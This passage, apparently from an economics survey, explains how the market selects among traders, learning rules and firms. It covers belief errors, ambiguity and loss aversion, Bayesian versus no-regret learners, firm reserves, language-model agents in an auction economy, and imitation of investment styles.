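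A trader who is too pessimistic does much worse than one who is too optimistic. QuantEcon maps the outcomes for risk aversions up to 6 and elasticities of 0.5 or more. A trader who overestimates growth by 0.2 points coexists with the accurate trader in 44% of this map, and in much of that area the elasticity is below 1. A trader who underestimates growth by 0.5 points coexists with the accurate trader in 17% of the map, and only where the elasticity is about 2 or more. A pessimist holds less of the asset that pays a premium, so he can stay in the market only by saving a lot.

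If the traders disagree about something that has no effect on the economy, such as a coin toss that everyone can see, betting on it earns no premium. The mistaken trader can still survive if the elasticity is greater than 1 + 1/γ, which is 1.2 for a risk aversion of 5. But he can never take over, because an inaccurate trader takes over only if his mistake leads him to collect a premium that accurate traders pass up.

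Borovička argues that much of the asset pricing literature uses preferences in the range where accurate and inaccurate traders both survive. That makes his result hard to dismiss, though his model assumes that people never correct their beliefs, even after observing centuries of growth.

### Traders who distrust the odds

A person may decline an even bet on a coin he has never seen tossed, whichever side he is offered. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and distinguish it from risk aversion, which is a dislike of risk even when the odds are known. Beker's *The Market Selection Hypothesis* lists attitudes to ambiguity, risk and the timing of consumption among the things that determine a trader's long-run fate. Condie (2008) and Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) studied the survival of ambiguity-averse traders. The calculations that follow use the survival index,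 which combines patience and belief error.

The strictest kind of ambiguity-averse trader has a range of probabilities in mind and judges every plan by the worst one in the range. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6 and doesn't affect the total supply of goods, and the trader thinks its chance is between 0.5 and 0.7. Accurate traders own most of the wealth, so the price is about 0.6. He judges a bet on the event as if its chance were 0.5 and a bet against it as if its chance were 0.7. Both look like losing bets, so he makes neither, and he survives with his share of the wealth intact. If his range were 0.5 to 0.55, he would bet against the event as if its chance were 0.55, and he would vanish. His stake would be the same as the half-cautious bettor's, but he wouldn't adjust it with the price as that bettor does.

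A cautious trader loses nothing by refusing side bets, but he does lose by refusing stock, because stock carries a risk that somebody has to bear. Suppose everyone in the economy that grows by 2% a year with a volatility of 3% has a relative risk aversion of 3 and standard preferences. The cautious trader thinks average growth could be anywhere between 1% and 3%. If he owns little, he buys no stock and behaves exactly like someone who believes growth averages 1.73%, the belief at which stock just stops being worth buying. This is a belief error of 0.004 a year, so his consumption halves relative to an accurate trader's about every 510 years.

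The cautious trader declines much faster while he is rich. If he owns nearly everything, he has to hold the stock because there is nobody to sell it to, and he prices it as if growth were only 1%. His error is then 0.056 a year, and his relative consumption halves in about 37 years. This kind of caution is therefore most damaging when it is widespread. The trader can lose most of his share within a few lifetimes and then keep a small remnant for many centuries.

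A milder kind of ambiguity-averse trader gives every theory some weight but dislikes plans whose prospects depend heavily on which theory is right. Suppose that he thinks the chance of a boom is either 55% or 45%, finds both equally credible, and that the truth is 50%. His plan gives him 2 units of satisfaction over the rest of his life after a boom and none after a slump, so he expects 1.1 units under one theory and 0.9 under the other. Suppose also that such a gap bothers him less the better off he is. (In this calculation, he averages the logarithms of 1.1 and 0.9.)

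He then acts as if the chance of a boom were 49.5%, which is a belief error of only 0.00005. But he also puts 0.5% more weight on the next period, because an extra unit of satisfaction is worth most to him under the gloomy theory. This works like a higher discount factor and adds 0.005 to his survival index, a hundred times what his error subtracts. As long as his prospects keep depending on which theory is right, he will outlast an accurate trader who has the same discount factor and doesn't mind ambiguity.

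If such gaps bother him equally at every level of satisfaction, he puts no extra weight on the future. Nothing then offsets his error, and he vanishes. Of two traders who seem equally wary of the unknown, one can therefore survive while the other vanishes, depending on how much their wariness makes them save.

### Traders who hate losing

A loss hurts a loss-averse investor more than an equal gain pleases him, even if both are small compared with his wealth. In 2015, Easley and Yang studied whether such investors survive. Suppose a loss hurts 2.5 times as much, and the investor compares his return with what a safe asset would have paid. As before, stock beats the safe asset by 6% a year on average, with a volatility of 18%.

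An investor who weighs losses about 2.5 times as heavily as gains can avoid stocks because he checks his account often, even when he knows the odds perfectly. Assuming normally distributed returns, a dollar in stock brings an average gain of 10.6 cents and an average loss of 4.6 cents over one year, if losing years count as zero gain and winning years as zero loss. He weighs that loss as 11.4 cents, so he stays out if little else matters to him. If he checked only every two years, he would buy, because the average gain would be 17.3 cents and the average loss 5.3 cents, which he would weigh as 13.2 cents.

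At these prices, the wealth of the accurate investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate. If both investors spend the same fraction of their wealth, the ratio of the loss-averse investor's wealth to the accurate investor's halves in about 22 years.

The speed also depends on how much each investor saves. Under standard preferences, the accurate investor expects better returns and so spends an extra 1.2% or so of his wealth each year, which lengthens the time it takes the loss-averse investor's relative wealth to halve from 22 years to 37. If both have an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5, the accurate investor responds to better returns by saving more, and the halving takes about 17 years. These estimates hold prices fixed. If most of the market were loss-averse, the stock's premium would have to be large enough for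 loss-averse investors to hold it, because someone has to own the stock.

### What caution does to saving and to risk taking

Nearly every form of caution leads people to take less risk, but the forms differ much more in how they affect saving. The table compares each cautious trader with an accurate, equally patient rival who lacks that kind of caution.

| Form of caution | Risk taking | Saving | Long-run result |
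|---|---|---|---|
| High risk aversion, supply within fixed bounds | less | more | survives |
| High risk aversion, growing economy, standard preferences | less | less | share shrinks toward zero |
| Overrated disasters, complete market | buys insurance at a bad price | buys insurance instead | loses wealth |
| Overrated disasters, only a bond to trade | no contract to choose | more | gains wealth, and both survive |
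| Judges plans by the worst odds, side bets only | none | unchanged | keeps his share |
| Judges plans by the worst odds, stock to hold, standard preferences, risk aversion of 3 | less, often none | more, but not enough | vanishes, slowly once he is small |
| Dislikes gaps between theories, less so when better off | slightly less | more | can outlast the rival |
| Loss aversion, fixed prices | little or none | depends on the elasticity | share shrinks |

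In the two rows about overrated disasters, the beliefs are the same and only the available contracts differ. A fearful person spends his money on overpriced protection if the market is complete and accumulates bonds if it isn't.

The extra saving a cautious trader needs to make up for lost growth depends on how much the risk he avoids would have earned. The loss-averse investor gives up 3.1 points of growth a year. If his rival spends 5% of his wealth each year, the investor would have to spend only 1.9% of his own to keep up. The trader who distrusts the growth forecasts also holds no stock once his share of wealth is small, but in his calmer economy this lowers his growth by only about 0.2 points a year. He could keep up with a rival who spends 5% by spending 4.8%.

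## Learning algorithms against Bayesian investors

Most of the mistaken traders discussed so far never learn from their losses. When traders do learn, the market selects among ways of learning as well as among beliefs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies this in the repeated betting market, where a trader's share of total wealth grows when the fraction of wealth they bet on the outcome that occurs exceeds its price. The paper compares Bayesian learning, which economists usually assume, with a method that computer scientists developed for automated decisions. Automated decisions now account for much of the trading on stock exchanges.

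### Two ways to learn

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible probabilities, called models, and gives each a weight. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6 and his list contains 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, each with a weight of one third. The fraction of his wealth he stakes on the event is the weighted average of the models, which is 0.6 at the start. After each round he multiplies every weight by the probability of the actual outcome under that model, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the event happens, the weights become 28%, 33% and 39%, and he stakes 0.611 in the next round. Over time, the weights on the wrong models shrink just as a mistaken trader's share of wealth does, so he soon stakes almost exactly 0.6.

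Unlike a Bayesian investor, a no-regret learner doesn't need a list of candidate models. After each round, it shifts its stakes in the direction that would have made its wealth grow faster. Its performance guarantees don't depend on the odds being fixed, and they hold even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

Regret is the growth an investor has lost compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Suppose the event happens in 7 of 10 rounds. The best fixed rule would have staked 0.7 on it every time. An investor who staked 0.6 every time has a regret of

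7 × log(0.7/0.6) + 3 × log(0.3/0.4) = 0.216,

so he ends up with about 19% less than the best fixed rule would have earned at the same prices. He made no mistake, because the true chance was 0.6 and the seventh success was luck. Easley and colleagues calculate that an investor who knows the odds has an average regret of about 0.5 when there are two outcomes, however long he trades.

A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero. Simple methods guarantee that total regret after T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, and better methods guarantee that it grows no faster than log T. Computer scientists usually count either guarantee as a success.

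### Regret decides who survives

That standard is too weak in a market. At every date, the logarithm of the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's equals its starting value plus the second trader's regret minus the first's. This is because both traders face the same prices and measure regret against the same fixed rule. Easley and colleagues conclude that a trader survives if and only if his regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant.

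Suppose two learners have regrets of log T and 2 log T after T rounds. Both are no-regret learners in the computer science sense, but their regrets differ by log T, so after 1,000 rounds the ratio of the first learner's wealth to the second's has grown 1,000-fold.

The theorem also explains why a Bayesian is so hard to beat when one of his models is true. His wealth always equals what he would have if he had divided his money among his models at the start, in proportion to their weights, and bet each share according to that model's probabilities. With three equally weighted models, this amounts to betting a third of his starting money according to the true probabilities from the first round. So he always has at least a third of the wealth of an investor who knew those probabilities from the start, and his regret is never more than log 3, or about 1.1, above that investor's.

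Suppose instead that a learner starts by giving equal weight to every chance from 0 to 1. This is Bayesian learning, and a standard no-regret algorithm called exponential weights bets in exactly the same way. The learner spreads its money over infinitely many models. After T rounds, only the models within about 1/√T of the truth have kept up with the informed investor, and the share of the starting money placed on them is proportional to 1/√T. If the event happens in exactly 60% of rounds, the learner has about 1/8 of the informed investor's wealth after 100 rounds, 1/81 after 10,000 and 1/814 after a million. Its regret relative to that investor grows like half of log T. The three-model Bayesian falls behind the informed investor by only a factor of three, so the learner's share of wealth shrinks to zero when the two trade against each other.

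The disadvantage of considering more possibilities can also be measured round by round. After t rounds, a learner who estimates the chance from past outcomes has a belief error of about 1/(2t). These errors shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. The three-model Bayesian's errors shrink exponentially, so their sum is finite.

This elimination is slow. A trader with a fixed mistake loses half his relative wealth at regular intervals, while the open-minded learner takes four times as many rounds for each further halving. With one bet per trading day, 10,000 rounds take 40 years, and by then the learner has about 1/27 of the three-model Bayesian's wealth.

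Easley and colleagues simulated several contests with a true chance of 0.7. In one contest, a Bayesian with three models traded against a Bayesian with four, and both lists included the truth. Both traders survived, as the theorem requires. By the formula for a Bayesian's wealth, the trader with the shorter list ends up with four sevenths of the money, and the early gap between them never closes. In another contest, a Bayesian drove out a no-regret learner that chose among the same three models. The learner used UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks whichever model looks best after adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The Bayesian weighs every model against every outcome, whereas UCB must sometimes bet on inferior models to learn about them.

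### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian who doesn't consider the true model becomes certain of whichever of his models is closest to it. His belief error then stays constant, so his regret grows in proportion to time, and Easley and colleagues prove that he vanishes against any no-regret learner. For example, if the true probability is 0.6 and his models put it at 0.55 and 0.65, an equal mixture of the two would give the correct probability, but Bayes' rule doesn't settle on mixtures.

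He can still do well for a long time, because he settles down quickly while the competitor is paying to learn. Let ε be the gap between the probability he settles on and the true one, and R the regret of an investor who knows the odds. The two traders are level again after τ rounds, where

competitor's regret after τ rounds = 2ε²τ + R.

The left side is what the competitor has lost by learning slowly, and the right side is what the Bayesian has lost by being wrong. The table gives solutions to this equation for two outcomes, assuming that the traders start with equal wealth and that the Bayesian has settled on his model from the start.

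| Competitor | Gap of 10 percentage points | Gap of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with three models, including the truth | 55 rounds | 5,500 rounds |
| Learner with regret log T | 250 rounds | 52,000 rounds |
| Learner with regret √T | 2,450 rounds | 25 million rounds |

These are upper limits, since 2ε² is the smallest belief error that a gap of ε can produce. The error is near this minimum when the event is close to an even chance and larger when the odds are lopsided. Against the slowest learner, a Bayesian who is wrong by one percentage point stays ahead for longer than most markets will exist, although under the theorem he eventually vanishes.

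In a million-round simulation of this case, the true probability was 0.7. The Bayesian's list of candidate probabilities was 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and a UCB learner's list had 0.7 instead of 0.8. The UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time in the second half of the run, but the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds. His wealth would have halved every 25 rounds against an investor who always bet 0.7. He lasted much longer against the UCB learner because it was still testing its worse rules.

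This simulation gives the no-regret learner a list of three options that includes the correct answer, though such a learner is supposed to work without that kind of knowledge. The proof covers learners that have no such list, but the simulation doesn't show how long the Bayesian would last against one of them.

### Small errors in updating

Bayesian learning can also fail when the true model is among those the learner considers. Suppose that in each round a coin toss decides whether he gives the new outcome slightly too much weight and earlier evidence slightly too little, or the reverse. These errors average zero, but Easley and colleagues prove that his beliefs never settle and that his regret grows in proportion to time.

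With an error of 10%, each round multiplies the old evidence by 0.9 or 1.1. One of each multiplies it by 0.99, so old evidence fades, typically losing half its weight in about 140 rounds. The learner therefore never gathers enough evidence to rule out the wrong model permanently, and a run of unusual outcomes can make that model plausible again.

The size of the error matters more than the theorem suggests. Suppose the list contains only 0.5 and the true value, 0.6. By a rough calculation, a learner with errors of 10% favors the wrong model about 4% of the time, and his wealth relative to an accurate trader's halves in roughly 1,000 rounds. With errors of 1%, the wrong model almost never regains noticeable weight. The learner's regret still grows in proportion to time, but too slowly for any competitor to profit from it within a realistic period.

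### Two hybrids

Bayesian learners do well because they quickly become certain, but the same certainty ruins them when they are wrong or the world changes. Suppose a Bayesian has two models, which give an event probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the true probability is 0.75 for 1,000 rounds and then switches to 0.25. On average he favors the wrong model for another 1,000 rounds, until the new evidence cancels the old. For most of that time, his wealth falls by about 42% a round relative to that of someone who noticed the change.

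Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to every model's weight after the update in round t, and then rescaling. After 1,000 rounds, even a model that fits the data very badly keeps a weight of about one in a million. When the truth switches, the learner needs only about 25 rounds to give the two models equal weight. If the odds never change, the additions shrink fast enough that his regret stays bounded, so he survives even against an investor who knows the truth. If the odds change a fixed number of times, his regret grows only like log T.

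This doesn't help if the truth was never on the list. For that case, they propose starting with the Bayesian rule while simulating a no-regret rule alongside it, and switching permanently to the no-regret rule if the Bayesian rule falls too far behind. A Bayesian with the right list can also fall behind through bad luck, so they set the threshold high enough that the probability of a mistaken switch over T rounds is at most 1/T. If the list is wrong, total regret grows only slightly faster than √T, so regret per round still shrinks to zero.

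That guarantee protects a trader's wealth much less than it sounds. Suppose the market runs for a million rounds, no stake may fall below 0.1, and the Bayesian from the simulation believes the probability is 0.8 when it is 0.7. By the paper's formula, he doesn't switch until about round 560,000. By then his wealth has halved more than 20,000 times relative to the no-regret rule's. To keep his money, a trader would need a much lower threshold for switching and would have to accept more mistaken switches.

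All of these results depend on wealth that compounds. According to Easley and colleagues, a slow learner in an auction or in online retail, where each period's profit is separate, earns less but isn't driven out. Learning speed affects survival again if the business reinvests its profits or if past results determine its next budget. These results also assume complete markets, odds that are fixed or change only occasionally, and traders too small to consider their own effect on prices.

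### Language-model agents that bid and go bankrupt

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market in which the traders are AI agents that solve tasks together. All the agents run on the same language model and differ only in their written instructions. Each has a condition for when it may act, a fixed bid and some wealth. At every step the eligible agents bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If the task succeeds, the last agent to act collects the reward.

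Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5, an answering agent bids 7, and a correct answer earns the answering agent 10. The planner pays its bid to the system, and each later agent pays its bid to the agent before it. If the answer is correct, the planner gains 3, the executor 2, and the answering agent 3. If it is wrong, the answering agent loses 7 and the other two keep their gains, so the answering agent can't afford to keep buying bad work.

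Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero. It makes slightly altered copies of rich agents and replaces bankrupt ones with corrected versions. It sets each newcomer's bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees that the newcomer acts at least once.

The selection theorem applies to situations that keep recurring and whose average payoffs don't change. In the long run, the highest bid among surviving agents is within a small margin of what the best possible specialist would earn by acting. An agent that bids more than it earns goes bankrupt. If the surviving bids are too low, a good newcomer can outbid them and still make a profit. A cautious bidder makes money each time it wins, but bolder newcomers can outbid it, and then rent uses up its savings.

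The proof assumes that good newcomers keep arriving, since selection doesn't create them. Friedman's argument similarly depended on an accurate trader being present. The theorem is also about bids, not about which agent ends up rich. Wealth protects an agent from bankruptcy and allows it to be copied, but doesn't raise its bid, so a rich agent has no more influence over the next step than a poor one with the same bid. A profitable agent can also go bankrupt after a run of early bad luck. Members of a cartel can escape selection as long as the cartel as a whole doesn't lose money, because payments between them cancel out.

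The experimental results are mixed. In its best run, a population of agents limited to short outputs went from 15.9% correct before training to 57.0% after it on a set of competition mathematics problems. A single unrestricted agent using the same model got 51.9%, which is higher than the population's average of 43.9% across runs.

On questions about company filings, the population averaged 52.5%, while a single agent with all the tools scored 45.0%. The average fell to 26.0% without the corrected replacements, to 33.5% without copying rich agents, and to 48.0% without the auction. The test had only 20 questions, so the 4.5-point drop from removing the auction was less than one question. On accelerator design, where the goal was to find an efficient way to run a neural network on a chip, the population did about 9% better than a single agent.

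Two of the experiments are relevant to caution. In the first, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to every tool to a group of specialist agents that answered financial questions. The generalist's instructions grew into a long list of precautions, such as tracing every figure to its source, covering every period and cross-checking discrepancies. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while each type of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues attribute this to instructions that were too broad to give the generalist an edge on any one task. The generalist never disappeared, though, and one run can't show how much of its decline came from caution and how much from breadth.

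In the second experiment, agents improved a program that routes data between cloud providers, and the surviving instructions called for more care over time. The agent that requested costly evaluations began running quick checks first, and the one that submitted the final program began rechecking it. These precautions cost less than the failures they prevented. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a single instruction, but together they suggest that such a market can favor cheap, targeted checks without favoring caution in general.

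### Contests with real markets

Several groups have also let language models trade in live markets. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models each received a $10,000 account on Kalshi, an exchange whose contracts work much like Arrow securities, and traded without human intervention from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Four newer models traded for three days with simulated money. Their orders always went through, while the exchange often rejected live orders for lack of a counterparty, so *Prediction Arena* warns against comparing their results with those of the first six.

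Eight weeks is too short to tell skill from luck. Suppose one of six traders is excellent, with an average yearly return that exceeds the safe rate by as much as its yearly volatility, and the other five have the same volatility but no skill. If their results are independent, the excellent trader finishes first after eight weeks about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in six by luck alone. If all six have no skill and a yearly volatility of 60%, the winner typically ends about 30 percentage points above the average.

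The excellent trader would need about four years of results before its average return was two standard errors above zero. Few models stay in use that long, and *Prediction Arena* already labels its first six models "legacy". Accounts of $10,000 are also too small to affect prices much, and nobody reinvests the winners' gains on a scale that would push other traders out.

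## Firms that keep reserves and strategies that spread by copying

A trader's winnings add to his stake automatically. A firm's profits add to its capital only if its owners leave them in the business, though it can also raise money from outsiders. Sidney Winter (1964, 1971) and Nelson and Winter (1982) studied selection through retained earnings. In the 1982 model, as Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable. Firms that use it grow fastest and come to dominate. Investors can also select among firms by refusing money to those with poor results. Friedman conceded that outside money could keep a losing firm alive, so this kind of selection eliminates bad firms only if investors can recognize them.

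### Why the profit-maximizing firm goes bankrupt

The market selection hypothesis, applied to firms, assumes that the most profitable firm is also the one that lasts. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) shows that this can be false when earnings are uncertain. In its model, a firm's earnings vary at random around a positive average. The firm keeps whatever it doesn't pay out as dividends in reserve, and it fails when its reserves reach zero. Profit means the expected value of all future dividends, discounted at the market interest rate. Dutta and Radner don't measure profit by earnings because a manager who maximized expected earnings would never pay investors a dividend.

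An extra dollar in reserve makes failure less likely, but the owners have to wait for it, and each further dollar adds less safety than the one before. Above a certain level, a dollar is worth more to the owners as a dividend. The profit-maximizing firm therefore pays no dividends while its reserves are below that level and pays out everything above it. Because its reserves are capped, a long enough run of losses will eventually empty them, and Dutta and Radner prove that the average time until this happens is finite.

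A firm that pays a fixed dividend smaller than its average earnings has no cap. After a few good years, its reserves may be so large that no likely run of losses could exhaust them. If its average earnings and their variance don't change,

chance of never failing = 1 − exp(−2 × (average earnings − dividend) × starting reserves ÷ variance of earnings).

The table applies their formulas to a firm that starts with $5.7 million in reserve and earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The interest rate is 10%, and reserves earn nothing.

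| Dividend policy | Expected value of dividends | What happens to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves capped at $5.7 million (maximizes profit) | $10.0 million | fails, after 27 years on average |
| Reserves capped at $10 million | $7.9 million | fails, after 274 years on average |
| Fixed dividend of $0.9 million a year | $6.9 million | 25% chance of never failing |
| Fixed dividend of $0.5 million a year | $4.4 million | 76% chance of never failing |

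Raising the cap delays failure by centuries but doesn't prevent it. The most cautious firm will probably last forever, but its dividends are worth less than its starting cash, so its investors would do better to close it on the first day. The profit maximizer's lifespan also depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5%, its owners are more willing to wait, so the best cap is $8.4 million and the firm lasts about 120 years on average.

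The proof that profit maximizers fail rests on three main assumptions about the firm. It always has some course of action with positive average earnings, every course of action carries some risk, and extra capital adds less to average earnings than the market interest rate. The last assumption matters most because, if reserves earned the full market rate, holding them would cost the owners nothing and they would have no reason to cap them. In the model, the firm also can't raise new money after heavy losses. Dutta and Radner argue informally that allowing rescues would not change much if each one cost more than the last, because the owners would eventually prefer to scrap the firm.

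In this model, a profit-maximizing firm that can choose among projects is cautious when it has almost no reserves. It picks the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as a manager who cared only about survival would. When its reserves are at the cap, it picks the project with the highest average earnings, however risky.

### Why investors fund the other firms

Investors fund only profit maximizers if many equally good firms compete for the money, because each firm must then offer investors everything it can. All the funded firms eventually fail.

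If the best firms are scarce, they can pay investors the going return and have something left over. An entrepreneur might, for example, be able to keep a fifth of the dividends and still satisfy his investors. If he leaves that fifth in the firm instead, the investors receive the same payments. By the time an identical profit-maximizing firm would have gone bankrupt, his still has all the money he left in it. From then on he can pay out less than the firm earns on average, which gives it a chance of lasting forever.

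Dutta and Radner extend this to a market that new firms keep entering. The number of profit maximizers levels off because old ones fail about as fast as new ones arrive, while firms that never fail accumulate. For example, if ten profit maximizers like the one in the table start every year, about 275 will exist at any time in the long run. If ten firms that pay $0.9 million a year also start every year, two or three of each year's ten will never fail. There will be about 275 of these permanent firms after 110 years and 2,500 after a thousand. The profit maximizers' share of all firms therefore goes to zero, though very slowly.

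This result concerns the number of firms, not wealth. An investor whose firm fails has already collected his dividends and can put them into a new firm. In a 1992 model of competition between firms by Dutta and Sundaram, firms that aim to survive come to outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. The result also depends on defining profit as dividends. Nelson and Winter meant earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that profit maximizers would win in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model.

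### Efficient firms that lose to inefficient ones

Profit maximizers can also fail to make the economy efficient when there is no uncertainty. Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) models an economy in which each capitalist owns one firm, can't borrow, and buys inputs with the firm's earnings from the previous period. If two owners are equally patient and have the same technology, the one whose firm keeps earning less vanishes. This result supports Friedman but doesn't resolve Koopmans's objection that prices change as capital moves.

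In the simplest example, two firms use the same input to make two goods, say spectacle frames and lenses. One firm makes mostly frames and the other mostly lenses. Both maximize profit, and both are needed. Consumers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, so a small surplus of frames makes their price collapse. When a 1% change in relative prices changes the proportions people buy by only 0.25%, the firms' shares of capital never settle. If the frame maker starts with 60% of all capital, the price of frames falls and its share drops to 40% in the next period. Frames are then scarce, and its share rises to 81%, then drops to 33%, then rises to 91%. Its efficient share is 53%, and it settles there only if a 1% price change alters the proportions by more than about 0.4%.

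Adding two inefficient firms makes the outcome worse. The table shows what each firm makes from one unit of input.

| Firm | Frames | Lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Frame specialist | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Lens specialist | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Wasteful frame maker | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Wasteful generalist | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The two specialists could together replace either wasteful firm. If nine tenths of a unit of input went to the frame specialist and one tenth to the lens specialist, they would make 0.905 frames and 0.19 lenses, more of both than the wasteful frame maker. But Blume and Easley find that only the two wasteful firms operate in the long run if consumers respond by less than about 0.12%.

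The reason is that large swings in returns slow growth. At a response of 0.11%, prices alternate between two levels. The frame specialist's share of capital roughly doubles in one period and halves in the next. Its average gain is 25% a period, yet it ends each pair of periods about 1.4% smaller. The wasteful frame maker gains only 19% a period on average, but it breaks even because its swings are milder. The lens specialist loses 44% every two periods. If the two specialists merged, they could divide capital between frames and lenses, and they would drive out the wasteful firms.

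Efficient newcomers don't always displace wasteful firms either. Blume and Easley simulated an economy with only the wasteful firms, then introduced the frame specialist with a third of all capital, and the specialist lost all of it.

If every investor could foresee prices, nobody in a capital market would fund a wasteful firm. If some investors are mistaken, whether a firm survives depends on whether the investors who back it survive. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone forecast correctly, while his rival always puts an eighth of his money into a firm that wastes a fifth of its output. The better-informed investor takes over only if he starts with more than 99.9% of the wealth, because his forecasts are wrong while the rival still has money. Blume and Easley chose his investment rule to produce this result, and other rules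 let him take over whatever share of the wealth he starts with. In their examples with investors who have logarithmic utility, an investor who also predicts the effects of his rival's mistakes drives the rival out, but they doubt that anyone could know so much.

### What data on plants show

Friedman's argument concerns profit, but economists who test for selection often measure productivity instead, and they usually know only a plant's revenue, not its prices. For example, two plants might each spend $100 on inputs. One makes 120 units and sells them for $0.90 each, while the other makes 100 units and sells them for $1.10 each. The second plant earns $110 against $108, so it looks more productive, although it produces fewer units from the same inputs. If the first plant then closes, an economist using revenue data would wrongly conclude that the market had eliminated the less efficient plant.

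Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008) by studying industries where they could observe each plant's quantities and prices separately. Plants with lower prices had higher physical productivity, which counts units of output, but lower revenue productivity. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up two reasons why plants survive, efficiency and strong demand for their products, and had underestimated the effect of each. Foster and colleagues also found that young plants charge less than established ones, so revenue data understate how productive new plants are and how much they add to an industry's productivity growth.

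This evidence supports Alchian's version of the argument more than the stronger version. Survival depends on profitability, and a plant can be profitable because it is efficient or because customers like its product. The findings don't show whether surviving plants come close to maximizing profit, or whether they keep larger reserves than plants that close.

### Copying instead of elimination

A firm with a bad method can also copy a better one, so a bad method can disappear without any firm failing. But copying alone doesn't ensure that profit maximizers survive in the model of Dutta and Radner, who argue that if competitors need any time to copy the best technology, some firms that don't maximize profit will still find funding.

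Blume and Easley think that whether copying or shifts in wealth matter more depends on which is faster. In the housing market of Ithaca, the small town in New York where they work, sales are infrequent and people may learn from each other faster than they trade. In large financial markets, traders may learn much more slowly than they trade, so shifts in wealth should matter most. In the betting market, a trader who believed 50% when the truth was 60% lost half his relative wealth every 34 bets. That takes seven weeks for someone who bets every trading day, but 340 years for someone who buys a house once a decade. The house buyer's neighbors would have changed his beliefs, for better or worse, long before then.

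*Social contagion and the survival of diverse investment styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) models investing ideas that spread from person to person. Each investor chooses one of two styles, such as buying cheap stocks or fast-growing ones, and has a fixed probability of choosing the first, called his philosophy. Investors with higher returns attract more followers, who adopt the same philosophy. In the basic model, the number of followers equals the investor's gross return, so an investor who doubles his money gets twice as many followers as one who breaks even.

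The philosophy that spreads fastest follows the same formula as the Kelly rule. If one style is the bet that raises the stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%, and the other is cash, that philosophy is to choose the bet with a probability of 25%, which is also the growth-maximizing stake. Each investor puts everything into one style, but only about a quarter of the philosophy's followers hold the risky one at any time, which protects the group from a bad outcome. Both styles therefore survive, although a single philosophy takes over. The result holds as long as neither style is too much better than the other.

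Copying and wealth selection give different results when the number of followers doesn't grow in proportion to returns, perhaps because people talk more about big wins. If the number of followers grew with the square of the gross return, the winning philosophy would choose the risky style 38% of the time. An investor who put that share of their own wealth into the risky style would exceed the growth-maximizing stake. Hirshleifer and colleagues compare such a philosophy to a virus that spreads at its host's expense. They also find that following the majority slows the spread of the better philosophy, and that an attraction to novelty helps more philosophies survive and can cause bubbles.

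*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, October 2026) uses a simpler model, which divides traders into disciplined ones and ones who trade on emotion or rules of thumb. The more successful type grows at the other's expense, at a speed proportional to the gap in performance. Each type's performance depends on how common the other is. Disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that the others create, and the others benefit from the more accurate prices that disciplined traders bring. With Zhang's illustrative numbers, the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders, wherever it starts. If each type harms the other instead, 37.5% becomes a tipping point, and disciplined traders take over if they start above that share and disappear if they start below it.

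The two types coexist in this model because Zhang assumes that they help each other. If one type's gain from trading were the other's loss, as in the betting market, the two benefits would cancel in Zhang's equations, and the type with the advantage after costs would take over completely. The model includes no data showing which case applies to real markets. It also uses the same equation for imitation and flows of capital. Blume and Easley had criticized this type of equation in 2008 as a special case that economists often use only out of habit.

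### Evidence that would separate the two

Prices alone can't show whether traders copied each other or wealth changed hands. Ann, who believed the chance of rain was 60%, and Ben, who believed 30%, started with equal wealth and a price of 45 cents. If the price later rises to 52 cents, Ann may have won money until she held 73% of the total, or Ben may have raised his estimate to 44% after talking to her. To tell these apart, a researcher needs each trader's wealth and stakes at both dates. The change in the average stake then splits exactly into two parts:

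change in average stake = sum of (old wealth share × change in own stake) + sum of (change in wealth share × new stake).

The first sum is the effect of people switching strategies, and the second is the effect of wealth moving between them. A large first sum doesn't prove imitation, because traders may also learn from their own losses. It would be evidence of imitation if people switched soon after someone they know had done well, and chose that person's strategy over another that did equally well.

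Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest testing their model by using mutual fund holdings or social media to check whether a style gains investors after its returns rise. But fund holdings measure money, and a successful style gains money even if nobody copies it. Counting investors would be a better test. The clearest evidence of copying would be a style that keeps attracting people while earning less than the alternatives.

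The speed at which a trading style spreads also helps show whether people are copying it, because differences in returns alone shift wealth slowly. A style that holds 10% of all money and beats the rest by 5% in a year grows to about 10.4%. If its share reaches 15%, most of the increase came from people who moved their money into it. Fund clients often leave losing managers for winning ones, so bad managers can appear to be eliminated by their losses when much of the change comes from clients' decisions.

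For firms, the corresponding comparison is between changes within surviving plants and the closure or shrinkage of others. It requires data on physical output as well as revenue, because with revenue data alone, a plant that had only raised its prices would look as if it had copied a better method.

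## Evidence from experiments and trading records

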